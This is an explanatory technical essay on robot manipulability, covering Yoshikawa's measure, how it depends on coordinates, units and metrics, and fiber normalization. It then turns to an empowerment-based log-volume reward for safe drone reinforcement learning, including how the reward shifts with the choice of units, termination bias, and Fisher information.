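Let q be the list of joint angles and x the position of the hand. The hand's velocity is J times the list of joint speeds, where J, the *Jacobian matrix*, contains the partial derivatives of the hand's coordinates with respect to the joint angles. Suppose that the joints can turn at any combination of speeds whose squares add up to at most 1. These combinations fill a ball, and J turns the ball into an ellipsoid of hand velocities. Yoshikawa (1984), in *Measure of Manipulatability for Robot Manipulators*, wanted a single number for an arm's ability to position and orient its hand, for use in design, control and planning. The number, now known as *manipulability*, is

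w = √det(J Jᵀ).

The volume of the ellipsoid is w times the volume of the unit ball. If the arm has as many joints as the hand has coordinates, w is |det J|. In a very short time h, a hand that moves in a plane can reach an ellipse of area approximately πh²w around its present position, so manipulability is a reachable-set volume with a very short horizon.

Consider an arm that moves in a plane and has two links, each 1 metre long. Let q₁ be the angle of the shoulder and q₂ the angle by which the elbow bends the forearm away from the line of the upper arm, so that q₂ is 0 degrees for a straight arm and 180 degrees for a fully folded one. The hand is at

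x = cos q₁ + cos(q₁ + q₂), y = sin q₁ + sin(q₁ + q₂),

and differentiating gives w = |sin q₂|. The shoulder angle drops out, because turning the whole arm about its base rotates the ellipse without changing its area. An elbow angle of 90 degrees scores 1, the maximum, and an angle of 120 degrees scores 0.866. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Robotic Systems in Cooperative Missions* (2015) uses this result to choose the posture in which a mobile robot with a two-link arm should handle an object.

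A straight arm has a manipulability of 0 because the ellipse flattens into a line segment as the elbow straightens. Northwestern University's video lesson *5.4. Manipulability* illustrates this. When the arm is straight, the hand can still swing sideways, but at that instant it cannot move towards or away from the shoulder. In practice, manipulability is often used to warn that such a posture, called a *singularity*, is near.

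### The same arm in polar coordinates

Suppose we describe the hand's position by its distance r from the base and its bearing, as a range finder mounted at the base would. A small patch with ordinary area dA has area dA/r in these coordinates, so each posture's score is divided by r. Since r is 2cos(q₂/2), it is 1.414 metres at 90 degrees and 1 metre at 120 degrees. The score becomes 0.707 at 90 degrees and 0.866 at 120 degrees, which reverses the ranking.

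The polar score simplifies to sin(q₂/2), which keeps rising until the arm is completely folded. Maximizing it would fold the forearm almost onto the upper arm, where the Cartesian score is near zero. At the complete fold, the hand is at the base and has no bearing, so polar coordinates don't work there. The polar score is high near the fold because a small movement close to the base changes the bearing a great deal. The polar score is sensible if the arm must keep a marker on a target as seen from the base, but square centimetres are the better unit if the arm places components on a table.

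The 90-degree posture ranks ahead as long as a square centimetre at 1 metre from the base counts less than 1.155 times as much as one at 1.414 metres. Polar coordinates make it count 1.414 times as much, which reverses the ranking. Nesting cannot settle which posture ranks higher, because over a short enough time the two reachable sets do not overlap.

### What the objections apply to

Doty et al. (1995), in *Robot Manipulatability*, criticized dexterity measures throughout the literature, arguing that those built on the eigenvalues, eigenvectors or singular values of the Jacobian J have no invariant physical meaning. Azad, Babič and Mistry (2019), in *Effects of the weighting matrix on dynamic manipulability of robots*, explain the objection through units. If an arm has both hinges and sliding joints, the columns of J have different units, so computing J Jᵀ means adding quantities with incompatible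 units. They note that many researchers kept using the measure based on J Jᵀ anyway.

For a telescoping arm on a single hinge, changing the unit of length can change the ellipse's longest direction without changing how the arm's postures rank by volume. With the arm extended to 0.5 metres, one radian per second at the hinge moves the hand sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and one metre per second at the slide moves it outwards at 1 metre per second, so the ellipse is twice as long outwards as sideways. In centimetres, one unit of slide speed is only 1 centimetre per second, while one unit of hinge speed still moves the hand at 50 centimetres per second, so the ellipse is 50 times as long sideways as outwards. The ranking stays the same because the arm's manipulability equals its extension in either unit.

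When an arm has more joints than it needs, the choice of units can affect which posture has the larger volume. In that case det(J Jᵀ) is a sum of squares, one for each way of choosing just enough joints. If the arm mixes hinges and slides, these squares may have different units, so changing from metres to centimetres can multiply them by different factors.

A related objection concerns hands that turn as well as move. In *On the Invariance of Manipulability Indices*, Staffetti, Bruyninckx and De Schutter argue that these combined velocities have no natural norm, or measure of total size, so any index that uses a norm contains an arbitrary choice. They conclude that manipulability is neither invariant nor natural. Suppose a gripper turns at 1 radian per second about its wrist. Its linear speed is zero if we track the wrist, but 0.1 metres per second if we track a fingertip 10 centimetres away.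 Even after we choose a conversion between radians and metres, the gripper's total speed depends on which point we track.

This objection is weaker against volume than against speed. Tracking a different point adds a multiple of the turning speed to the linear velocity. This shears the set of velocities, slanting it without changing its volume. Changing the weight given to a radian multiplies every volume by the same number. So if a hand can move and turn in every direction, neither choice affects the ranking by volume. For example, suppose we add a wrist joint and a third link to the two-link arm, and count two linear velocities and one angular velocity. The score is still |sin q₂|, whatever the length of the third link.

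Up to a constant factor, only one measure of volume for positions and orientations does not depend on where the observer stands or which point of the hand the observer tracks. If only the hand's position in a plane matters, the corresponding measure is ordinary area. This is a good argument for Cartesian coordinates when no place is special, but in most jobs some places are, such as the tray that holds the parts.

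Northwestern University recommends separate ellipsoids for linear and angular velocity, which avoids mixing units. However, separate scores can hide a dependence between the two velocities. At 90 degrees, the two-link arm has a positive score for moving its hand and another for turning it, but the joint speeds that give the hand a particular linear velocity also determine how fast it turns.

Shifting or rotating a Cartesian frame for the task coordinates, meaning the coordinates of the hand, does not change manipulability, because a shift leaves velocities unchanged and a rotation has determinant 1. Changing units can change manipulability scores but not their ranking, provided the velocity set has full dimension. Switching to polar coordinates can change both the scores and the ranking.

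The remedy is to choose a metric for the joints and another for the hand. van den Doel and Pai (1993), in *Performance Measures for Robot Manipulators*, set out a general version of Yoshikawa's measure: the volume of hand movement obtained per unit volume of joint movement. If G is the joint metric and H the hand metric, the score is

√det(J G⁻¹ Jᵀ H).

Changing the joint coordinates changes J and G in ways that cancel, and changing the hand coordinates does the same to J and H. When both metrics are the identity matrix, the formula reduces to Yoshikawa's. In *The influence of coordinates in robotic manipulability analysis*, Lachner, Schettino and colleagues (2020) use a metric to remove the dependence on joint coordinates. They then apply an operation from tensor algebra to obtain a matrix and an ellipsoid that do not depend on the hand's coordinates either.

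A score that uses a metric only on the joint space still depends on the coordinates chosen for the hand. *A Coordinate Invariant Index for Manipulability Analysis in Surgical Robotics* (Pecorella, Siciliano and Ficuciello, 2020) uses √det(J G⁻¹ Jᵀ), where G is the robot's inertia matrix. This score is the same in all joint coordinates, but switching the hand from Cartesian to polar coordinates would divide it by r. The paper compares the score with an older index along an arc like the first part of a surgical stitch, made with a tool that had to pass through a fixed incision. When both translation and rotation were considered, one index rose where the other fell. The older index measures how evenly the robot can move in different directions, so the metric alone cannot explain this disagreement. *Enhancing Robustness in Manipulability Assessment* (2024) makes the more cautious claim that including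 a robot's dynamics can reduce the sensitivity to coordinates.

The formula does not specify which G and H to use. In *Performance Measures for Constrained Systems*, van den Doel and Pai (1995) say one should choose them to suit the problem.

### Weighting the hand's movements by the task

H is where a task-weighted metric enters. The simplest version uses a *characteristic length* L to convert turning into distance. For a hand that moves in a plane and turns through an angle φ, the squared length of a small movement is

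dx² + dy² + L² dφ².

If L is 0.1 metres, a turn of one radian counts as much as a movement of 10 centimetres. L represents how much turning the job requires relative to moving, so it should be chosen based on the job. It could be the distance from wrist to fingertip, so that a turn counts by how far it moves the fingertip. Tuning L to make the ellipsoid look as round as possible would adapt the job to the robot.

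Another method divides each component of velocity by the speed the job requires. Suppose a packing robot must move at 1 metre per second horizontally and 0.25 metres per second vertically. Then H is diagonal with entries 1 and 16, and a length of 1 along either axis means that the robot just meets the requirement. Suppose one posture allows 2 metres per second horizontally and 0.2 vertically, and another allows 1.1 and 0.3. The products of the two speeds, which are proportional to the areas, are 0.4 and 0.33 before weighting and 1.6 and 1.32 after, so the first posture's area is 21 percent larger either way. But only the second posture meets both requirements. The areas don't show this, but the half-lengths of the weighted ellipses do, since they are 2 and 0.8 for the first posture and 1.1 and 1.2 for the second.

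Constant weights, whether they come from a characteristic length or from required speeds, therefore act like a change of units and don't change how full-dimensional sets rank by volume. Only weights that vary from place to place can change the ranking. If the parts tray is 1 metre from the two-link arm's base, a metric that counts movements near the tray as longer can put the 120-degree posture ahead without using polar coordinates.

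Some work does not use volume at all. *Scale-Invariant Manipulability Shape Tracking Across Heterogeneous Manipulators* (2026) transfers postures between robots of different builds by rescaling every ellipsoid to unit determinant, which keeps its orientation and the ratios of its axes. In one test, three other arms imitate a reference arm this way. Discarding absolute size makes sense if a large industrial arm is to imitate a small one, but the axis ratios that remain are what changed when the telescoping arm switched to centimetres. The method measures the mismatch between two ellipsoids with a distance that stays the same when the same linear map is applied to both, so changing the unit of one of the hand's coordinates does not affect it. Changing the unit of a sliding joint can still change the mismatch, because it reshapes each posture's ellipsoid differently.

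### What it costs to move the joints

The other matrix, G, is a *metric on effort*. It determines which combinations of joint speeds count as one unit of effort, and so which hand velocities belong to the ellipsoid. Changing G therefore alters the set of velocities itself, while changing H only alters how we measure that set.

Suppose that only the horizontal position x of the two-link arm's hand matters, so the arm has one more joint than it needs. The hand can reach x = 1 in two postures. In the first, the upper arm points straight up and the forearm is horizontal. Bending the elbow then moves the hand only vertically, so all horizontal speed comes from the shoulder. In the second, the upper arm points 60 degrees below the horizontal and the forearm 60 degrees above it. The shoulder then moves the hand only vertically, so all horizontal speed comes from the elbow. If the limit on joint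 speed counts both joints equally, the greatest horizontal speeds are 1 and 0.866, and the first posture ranks higher. If it counts each unit of shoulder speed as two, perhaps because the shoulder's motor is slow, the speeds are 0.5 and 0.866, and the second ranks higher. No choice of H could reverse the ranking, because the hand is at the same x in both postures.

This example depends on the arm having a spare joint. Without one, the effort metric divides |det J| by √det G, which can change the ranking of postures only if G varies from posture to posture.

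Physics supplies a natural G that does vary, the *inertia matrix* M. A robot's kinetic energy is half the squared length of its joint velocity when M is the metric. The ellipsoid then shows the hand velocities available for a fixed amount of kinetic energy, and van den Doel and Pai interpret its volume as the lightness of the arm. For a two-link arm with mass m₁ at the elbow and m₂ at the hand, the score is

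|sin q₂| / √(m₂(m₁ + m₂ sin² q₂)).

The link lengths have cancelled out, which affects how two arms compare. Suppose one arm has links of 1 metre and masses of 0.5 kilograms, and the other has half the lengths and half the masses. With both elbows at 90 degrees, the larger arm scores 1 and the smaller arm 0.25 if unit effort means unit joint speed. If unit effort means a fixed kinetic energy, the larger arm scores 1.41 and the smaller arm 2.83.

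Joint force, like energy, is a physical measure of effort. Yoshikawa's *Dynamic Manipulability of Robot Manipulators* (1985) describes the ellipsoid of hand accelerations that an arm can produce when the size of its joint forces is limited. If the arm has no spare joints and starts from rest, and gravity is ignored, the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to |det J|/det M. The table applies each measure to the two-link arm with 1-metre links, 0.25 kilograms at the elbow and 1 kilogram at the hand.

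| What is measured | Elbow at 90° | Elbow at 120° |
|---|---|---|
| Hand velocities per unit of joint speed, Cartesian | 1 | 0.866 |
| The same, polar | 0.707 | 0.866 |
| Hand velocities per unit of kinetic energy, Cartesian | 0.894 | 0.866 |
| Hand accelerations per unit of torque, Cartesian | 0.8 | 0.866 |

The last column is constant only because r and det M both happen to equal 1 at 120 degrees. Kinetic energy preserves the first ranking, as it does for this kind of arm whatever the masses. Limited torque reverses it, because the more bent arm holds the heavy hand closer to the shoulder, where the same torque accelerates it more. This reversal comes from changing the question about the motors while keeping the hand's coordinates the same, whereas the polar reversal came from a different view of which hand movements matter. Questions like the one about the motors are easier to settle,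 since one can look up a motor's torque limit or weigh an arm.

Azad and colleagues show that the choice of weighting matrix can change which posture ranks higher. They compare a matrix built from the joints' torque limits with one built from inertia. In one example, a planar arm with three equal links must accelerate its hand from a fixed position at 60 degrees to the horizontal. For each weighting, they search for the posture whose acceleration ellipsoid extends furthest in that direction. Measured with the torque weighting, the ellipsoid extends 3.18 units in the posture chosen for torque and 1.80 in the one chosen for inertia. Under the inertia weighting, the order reverses, with extents of 1.56 and 1.78. These are lengths rather than volumes, but the hand's position and the direction are the same in both postures, so the rankings differ only because effort is measured differently.

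If each motor has its own torque limit, the permitted torques fill a box rather than an ellipsoid. Azad and colleagues enlarge the torque ellipsoid until it contains the whole box, and criticize earlier researchers for leaving out this step. The accelerations calculated from the enlarged ellipsoid include every feasible one and some infeasible ones. For two motors, the enlarged ellipse has 1.57 times the area of the box, while the largest ellipse that fits inside the box has 0.79 times the box's area. The enlargement depends only on the number of motors, so it doesn't change the ranking of one robot's postures, but it can affect comparisons between robots with different numbers of motors.

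The effort metric can also determine whether the best posture changes smoothly as the hand moves. Van den Doel and Pai computed the best posture of a three-link planar arm as its hand moves in towards the base. When the metric weights all joint speeds equally, the best posture changes smoothly. When the metric is inertia, the best posture jumps when the hand is about 1.5 link lengths from the base, so the arm would have to change posture suddenly to keep its score at the maximum.

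### Comparing postures with the same hand position

Even when the effort metric comes from the motors, H must still be chosen. In *Fiber-Normalized Manipulability and Determinant Proxies*, Franchi and Mizzoni (2026) work out which comparisons require a choice of H.

An absolute score needs a reference metric from outside the ellipsoid, because the metric that the arm itself provides gives every ellipsoid the same volume. With D = J G⁻¹ Jᵀ, the ellipsoid at a given posture consists of the velocities v for which vᵀD⁻¹v ≤ 1. The matrix D⁻¹ is a metric on hand velocities that depends only on the arm and how effort is measured. The ellipsoid's coordinate volume is √det D times the volume of the unit ball, and measuring it with D⁻¹ multiplies this by 1/√det D. The result is always the volume of the unit ball, which is π in the plane, whether the hand can move easily in every direction or the arm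 is almost stuck.

That reference metric contributes a factor of √det H, which depends only on where the hand is. Franchi and Mizzoni call the set of all postures that put the hand at one position a *fiber* (more generally, all postures that give the same value of whatever the task controls). The factor is constant within a fiber, so every choice of H ranks the postures in the same order. Polar coordinates likewise multiply all scores in a fiber by one number, 1/r. A robot that rearranges its elbow while its hand stays still can therefore use Yoshikawa's original formula and find the same best posture as with any other task metric. At each posture in the fiber, the direction of fastest improvement is also the same for every H. Only the size of the improvement changes, which can affect how quickly an algorithm with a fixed step size converges.

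The result holds away from singularities and assumes that G stays fixed. The two postures at x = 1 belong to the same fiber, and penalizing shoulder movement more heavily reversed their ranking.

The factor can vary between fibers, so the ranking of postures in different fibers can change. The polar scores already showed that the 90-degree and 120-degree postures are in different fibers. For a two-link arm whose hand position is fixed in the plane, each fiber normally contains just two postures, mirror images with equal scores, so every interesting comparison is between fibers.

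To compare postures in different fibers without choosing H, Franchi and Mizzoni divide each score by the best score in its own fiber:

μ = score of the posture / best score available at the same hand position.

The factor √det H appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The ratio, called the *fiber-normalized manipulability*, lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in all coordinates and for every H. It still depends on G and on which features of the hand the task controls.

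The first numerical example is a planar arm with links of length 1 and 0.8, whose task variable is the hand's horizontal position p. It compares the ordinary score with one that uses a stretched coordinate, which multiplies the score by e^(0.9p), and one that uses a different metric, which multiplies it by e^(−0.9p). All three rank postures identically within a fiber, the set of postures with the same p, such as p = 0.6. Over all postures, their maxima differ. Calculating from the formulas, the maximum is at p = 0 for the ordinary score, with the arm pointing straight up or down, at p ≈ 1.34 for the stretched coordinate, and at p ≈ −1.34 for the different metric.

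A second example replaces the arm with two propellers on one axis. The state consists of their spin rates, and the task is to produce a given total force. The effort metric assigns a greater length to the same change in spin rate when the motor has less acceleration to spare. The ordinary score is highest when both propellers spin at about 1.83 units, in any combination of directions. With a coordinate stretched around a force of +5, the score is highest at spin rates near 1.76 and 1.73. With a metric weighted around −5, it is highest near −1.77 and −1.74, which produces a nearly opposite force. Franchi and Mizzoni chose these stretches and weights to make the effect visible, so the examples show that such reversals can occur but not how common they are in practice.

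They also let the required force change smoothly from 5.625 to −5.625 over six seconds. If spin rates could jump, the same rates would be best under every score at each moment, since each moment involves a single fiber. The best rates do jump, which real motors cannot do. When Franchi and Mizzoni limit how fast the rates may change, the propellers have to leave one good combination early to reach the next. The best time to leave depends on how a good score at one force is weighed against a good score at another, so the ordinary score and its two alternatives lead to different transitions. The fiber-normalized score gives the same transition whichever of the three it starts from. These results also hold when only the initial and final spin rates are fixed and a planner chooses the route between them.

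The normalized score does not depend on H, but it loses information about absolute ability. In the arm example, the best postures at p = 0, p = 1.34 and p = 1.79 (just short of full stretch) have ordinary scores of 1.97, 1.33 and about 0.21, but all three have a normalized score of 1. A robot that maximized μ alone would have no reason to avoid positions where its hand can barely move horizontally, as long as it adopted the best posture available there. For the two-link arm in the plane, every regular posture has a normalized score of 1. The reversal between the 90-degree and 120-degree postures therefore disappears only because the normalized score no longer ranks them.

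Normalizing also amounts to choosing weights. If the best score varies smoothly with the hand's position, μ equals the score under a task metric whose √det H is one divided by that best score. This metric gives the most weight to positions where the best score is lowest. That is reasonable for judging how well a robot uses its spare joints, but not for deciding where to put its workbench or which of two robots to buy. For questions about absolute ability, Franchi and Mizzoni recommend the unnormalized score, with physically meaningful choices of both G and H.

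## A drone rewarded for the volume it can still reach

Engineers use the scores in the last two sections to compare designs or postures, but volume can also serve as a reward while a robot learns by trial and error. Daubt and Redder presented one such method, C-STEP (short for Continuous Space-Time Empowerment for Physics-informed safe reinforcement learning), at a conference in March 2026. It rewards an agent for being near a target and for keeping a large collision-free volume within reach. A drone that is hemmed in by walls, or flying too fast to turn, can reach few places, so a small volume is a sign of danger. The method did well in simulation, but the behaviour it produces depends on the unit of length, which doesn't affect how full-dimensional sets rank by volume.

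### From infinite empowerment to log-volume

As noted earlier, ordinary empowerment is infinite for a deterministic agent in a continuum. The infinity comes from one of the two entropies in its formula. If a quantity Y has probability density f, its *differential entropy* is

h(Y) = −∫ f(y) log f(y) dy.

The differential entropy h of a quantity spread evenly over an interval of length w is log w, which falls without limit as w shrinks. The information that an action A carries about the next state S is h(S) − h(S|A). If the action fixes the next state exactly, h(S|A) is therefore minus infinity.

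Daubt and Redder get round this by imagining a little noise. They add to the next state a normally distributed error whose standard deviation, ε, is the same in every state. In one dimension h(S|A) is then ln(ε√(2πe)), whatever the action, and for small ε the empowerment is approximately

(largest possible h(S)) − ln(ε√(2πe)).

On a bounded set, the uniform distribution has the largest differential entropy, so the first term is the logarithm of the reachable set's length (or volume, in higher dimensions). The second term is the same everywhere, so they drop it. Suppose a drone can reach a 2-metre stretch of corridor from one place and a 1-metre stretch from another. With noise of 1 centimetre, the empowerments are 3.88 and 3.19 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). With noise of 1 millimetre, they are 6.18 and 5.49. The difference between the two places is ln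 2, or 0.69 nats, at both noise levels.

The phrase "the same in every state" depends on a choice of metric. The full difference h(S) − h(S|A) does not depend on coordinates, as *Coupled and Hidden Degrees of Freedom in Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2020) points out, because a change of coordinates adds the same amount to both entropies. But h(S) alone does depend on them. An error of 1 centimetre everywhere in x becomes, in the coordinate eˣ, an error that grows with eˣ. Someone who instead assumed a constant error in eˣ would get the logarithm of length in eˣ, and could rank the same two places in the opposite order. The entropy of small noise stays equal across states only under coordinate changes that scale volume by the same factor everywhere, such as changes of unit and rotations.

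Real noise could determine which metric to use, even if that noise varied with the state, but the noise in this derivation is hypothetical. Salge and colleagues observe that a deterministic simulation has no natural noise level.

### Estimating the volume from sampled flights

C-STEP measures the volume of the states the drone can occupy at exactly time T without having hit anything on the way. Computing this volume exactly is usually impractical, so the algorithm samples 150 control histories and simulates the flight each would produce over the next second. It draws a convex hull (the smallest convex body containing a set of points) around the endpoints to represent everything the drone could reach if there were no obstacles. It then groups the endpoints of the flights that collided, draws a hull around each group, and subtracts the volume of these hulls from that of the first hull. The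 score is the logarithm of the remaining volume. The drone needs a way to predict whether a flight would end in a collision, but it doesn't need a map.

The horizon matters more than the number of samples. If it is too long, every sampled flight hits something, and if it is too short, the walls make no difference. Daubt and Redder suggest starting with the time the drone needs to stop from its top speed.

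For the aircraft in the section on linear systems, the convex hull could not exceed the true volume, but the estimate for the drone can be too large or too small. The hull fills in any hollows in the true set, which adds volume. The algorithm may also wrongly subtract a spot behind a post because a straight flight to it hits the post, even though a curved flight can reach it. The hull also depends on coordinates, because a straight line on a map is generally a curve in range and bearing.

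A larger gap separates the definition from the algorithm. The definition covers the full state, which for a drone includes velocity. The algorithm starts every simulated flight at the drone's current velocity but records only the final position. Suppose a drone is flying at 1 metre per second straight towards a wall 1.5 metres away. It can speed up or brake at 2 metres per second squared, and its top speed is 2 metres per second, so the suggested horizon is one second. Within that time it can end up anywhere from its present position to the wall, and the score counts all 1.5 metres. But if it ends up in the last 14 centimetres, it will be moving too fast to stop before the wall, even if it speeds up first and then brakes for the rest of the second.

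### What the trained agents did

The basic reward in the experiments is e^(−d), where d is the distance to the target. C-STEP multiplies it by the log-volume:

reward = e^(−d) log(cV),

where V is the collision-free reachable volume and c is a positive number called the *safety coefficient*. Despite its name, a smaller c makes the agent more cautious. The comparison agents receive e^(−d) alone. They too have a reason to avoid walls, because a collision ends the episode and with it all further reward.

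In the first experiment, the agent pushes a ball through a maze that has a short, narrow route and a longer, wide route to the target. The agent trained on the basic reward takes the narrow route and collides more often than the C-STEP agent, which takes the wide one.

The second experiment uses a simulated drone in a space of 5 by 2.5 by 2 metres. The drone senses its velocity, its position relative to the target, and the distances to nearby surfaces along 180 laser beams. An obstacle's width and position change between episodes, so the drone can't memorize a route. Daubt and Redder tested the trained agents on 100 maps.

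| Agent | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reward | 82% | 6.56 s |
| C-STEP, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| C-STEP, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| C-STEP, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The C-STEP agents also kept further from the walls. Compared with the basic agent, the agent with c = 1 spent 73 percent less time within 0.1 metres of an obstacle, and the one with c = 0.5 spent 86 percent less. Within 0.5 metres, the reductions were only 3 and 19 percent.

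Daubt and Redder acknowledge that they ran no significance tests, comparisons with leading safety methods, ablation studies (which remove one component at a time) or trials on a physical drone. If we treat the 100 maps as independent trials, the gap between 82 and 99 percent is very unlikely to be due to chance differences between the maps, but the gap between 82 and 89 percent could easily be. Chance in training is harder to rule out, since the results appear to come from one trained agent per setting. The agent with c = 0.5 was both safer and slightly faster than the one with c = 1, although one would expect a trade-off between safety and speed.

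*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) shows the risk of relying on single runs. Hao trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. In one condition, Hao used a heavy penalty for collisions and trained ten policies that differed only in their random seeds. When the pillars were much wider than in training, only two of the ten still succeeded at least half the time.

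Hao's main result shows that a plain penalty for closeness can change behaviour a great deal. Hao penalized the arm for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar, without computing a reachable set. Across 30 policies for each reward, this penalty raised the average clearance from 8.4 to 47.9 millimetres. With the widest pillars, it raised the success rate from 7.5 to 89.4 percent. Without an ablation of C-STEP's reward, we can't tell how much of the drone's improvement came from measuring reachable volume and how much from any incentive to stay away from walls.

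### A change of unit is a change of c

Converting metres to centimetres multiplies every volume by a million, and so adds the same constant to every log-volume. If the agent maximized log-volume alone, the constant would make no difference. But C-STEP multiplies the logarithm by e^(−d), so the constant becomes an extra reward that is larger near the target. If the new unit multiplies volumes by k, the reward becomes e^(−d) log(ckV), which is exactly what we would get by keeping the old unit and replacing c with kc. (This assumes that d stays in metres. Changing its unit as well would alter how steeply the basic reward falls with distance.)

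We can see what c does by comparing a roomy place, where the drone can reach 4 cubic metres, with a tight one, where it can reach 2. The last column of the table shows how much closer to the target the tight place must be to earn the same reward per step.

| c, with V in cubic metres | log(cV), roomy | log(cV), tight | How much closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | no distance is enough |
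| 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 m |
| 10 | 3.69 | 3.00 | 0.21 m |
| 1,000,000 | 15.20 | 14.51 | 0.05 m |

The last row also shows what happens if a programmer sets c = 1 but computes V in cubic centimetres. The agent would then give up only about 5 centimetres of progress for twice the room, instead of 69. If the tight place is 40 centimetres closer to the target, it earns less than the roomy place when V is in cubic metres, but more when V is in cubic centimetres.

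In the drone experiments, raising c from its lowest to its highest tested value, a factor of 20, was equivalent to shrinking the unit of length by a factor of about 2.7. The success rate fell from 99 to 89 percent, and the average clearing time fell from 7.63 to 6.91 seconds. Switching from metres to feet has a larger effect, because it multiplies volumes by about 35. If someone made that switch in the volume calculation but left c at 0.5, the safest setting tested, the drone would behave as if c were 17.7, which is beyond the least cautious one.

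Because c can be tuned, a team that works in feet can reach the same behaviour as a team that works in metres. But the behaviour can change if someone copies the value of c without its unit. In three dimensions, c = 0.5 means 0.5 per cubic metre, so 1/c is a reference volume of 2 cubic metres. If we write the score as log(V/V₀), with V₀ = 2 cubic metres, it has the same value in every unit. This follows the advice in *Coupled and Hidden Degrees of Freedom in Stochastic Thermodynamics* to define differential entropy relative to a unit volume.

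Even when c is given with its unit, a value that suits one robot may not suit another. If a drone and its surroundings shrink to half their size, and the drone's speeds and accelerations also halve, its reachable volume falls to one eighth. With the same c, the smaller drone would be much more cautious relative to its size.

### When the volume falls below 1/c

The logarithm of cV is negative when V is less than 1/c, which is 0.1 cubic metres for c = 10, 1 cubic metre for c = 1, and 2 cubic metres for c = 0.5. Below this threshold, the reward falls as the drone gets closer to the target. With c = 1 and a reachable volume of 0.5 cubic metres, the reward per step is −0.26 at 1 metre from the target and −0.03 at 3 metres. A drone in a tight passage therefore has an incentive to back away from the target, unless it expects to reach more open space soon. As V approaches zero, the logarithm falls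 without limit, so a working program needs to set a minimum value for it.

Negative rewards also weaken the incentive not to crash. If a collision ends the episode, the agent receives zero reward from then on, which is better than a series of negative rewards. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this *termination bias*. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found that ending the episode early became a locally optimal strategy in an inverted pendulum example. It notes that a penalty for early termination, or a bonus for every step survived, can reduce the problem. Hao may have encountered termination bias too. The arm's rewards were mostly negative, and in preliminary runs where collisions ended the episode, the policy without the clearance penalty came to collide every time. Hao then let episodes continue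 after a collision.

The drone results show no sign of this problem, since the agent with the highest threshold, 2 cubic metres, had the fewest failures. But a smaller c, or a larger unit of length, would raise the threshold and make negative rewards more common.

The sign also complicates a safety guarantee that Daubt and Redder suggest. They argue that if the average reward after training is positive, the reachable volume exceeds c on average. The formula puts the threshold at 1/c rather than c, and the conclusion does not follow even with that correction. Suppose c = 1 and a drone spends 30 steps far from the target, where e^(−d) is 0.05 and V is 0.5. It then spends one step at the target, where V is 4. The rewards add up to about 0.35, so the average reward is positive, but the average volume is only 0.61. The average reward gives more weight to steps near the target, although a drone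 can hit a wall anywhere.

### The case for ordinary volume

Ordinary physical volume is a much less arbitrary choice for a drone that has to avoid walls than it was for a mixture of positions and angles. A metre is the same length in every direction and everywhere in the room, and the drone keeps its size and shape as it moves. As with the position of a robot's hand, ordinary volume is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that shifts and rotations leave unchanged, and c absorbs that factor.

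This supports the choice of route in the maze. If the ball starts on the centre line of a passage, every manoeuvre that fits in the narrow passage also fits in the wide one. The reachable set in the wide passage therefore contains a shifted and perhaps rotated copy of the set in the narrow passage, and is at least as large under any measure that shifts and rotations leave unchanged. A density that gave extra weight to the narrow passage could reverse the order, but it would need a justification, such as something valuable there.

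Because log-volume measures physical size, it also gives a very low score to an agent whose outcomes all lie close together. Ji and colleagues identified this as a weakness of empowerment, which can score such an agent very high. But log-volume can also give a low score to an agent whose outcomes are far apart. A passage 5 metres long and 20 centimetres square has a volume of 0.2 cubic metres, slightly less than a cube with sides of 60 centimetres. Scoring the passage below the cube is reasonable for avoiding walls, but it is a poor way to judge how far the drone can travel.

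The argument from physical space covers only positions. LaValle (2020), in *Defining measure*, warns that an invariant measure may not exist for a general state space, which can include velocities. Suppose one drone can finish at any speed from 0 to 2 metres per second, and another at any speed from 3 to 4.5. The first has the wider range of speeds, 2 metres per second against 1.5, but the second has the wider range of kinetic energy, 5.6 joules per kilogram against 2. Including the final velocity would let the score reflect the danger in those last 14 centimetres before the wall, but someone would first have to decide how much each difference in speed should count.

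## Empowerment under noise and the information-geometric metric

C-STEP assumes a small error in the drone's next position, equally large everywhere, and then drops it from the score. The errors of real motors and sensors may be larger in some states than in others. If we keep those errors in the calculation, empowerment becomes finite and defines its own metric, in which two states are far apart if the sensors can easily distinguish them. Reachable sets then rank the same way in all coordinates, but the ranking depends on the sensors.

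### What actions can transmit

Empowerment treats an agent's surroundings as a communication channel from its actions A to its later sensor readings Z. The information that passes through the channel is, as before, a difference between two entropies:

I(A; Z) = h(Z) − h(Z|A)

This amount depends on how often the agent chooses each action. The agent's empowerment is the *channel capacity*, the largest value this amount can take across all possible action frequencies.

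Empowerment is the maximum over all probability distributions of actions, so duplicate actions don't distort the score. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same outcome. If the agent chose all 100 equally often, the outcome would carry only about 0.06 nats of information about the action. If it chose the unusual action half the time, the outcome would carry ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the correct score for two options.

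As with the drone, an invertible relabelling doesn't change the capacity as long as it applies to the errors too, because anyone who knows the relabelling can undo it. A relabelling that merges readings, such as rounding, can lower the capacity but not raise it.

### Fisher information

To express capacity as a volume, we need to know how well a sensor separates neighbouring states. Let p(z|s) be the probability density of the reading z when the true state is s. *Fisher information* measures how sharply these probabilities change with the state:

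I(s) = average over z of (∂ log p(z|s) / ∂s)².

Suppose the sensor's reading z is the true state s plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The derivative of log p(z|s) with respect to s is then (z − s)/σ², and the average of its square, the Fisher information I(s), is 1/σ². With I(s) as the metric, a small change ds has length ds/σ, which is the change measured in standard deviations of the error.

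With n coordinates, Fisher information is a matrix G(s), called the *information-geometric metric*. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to sᵢ and sⱼ. If the errors are normal with constant covariance, G is the inverse of their covariance matrix. Distances under this metric do not depend on how one parameterizes the states, as Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) point out in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*.

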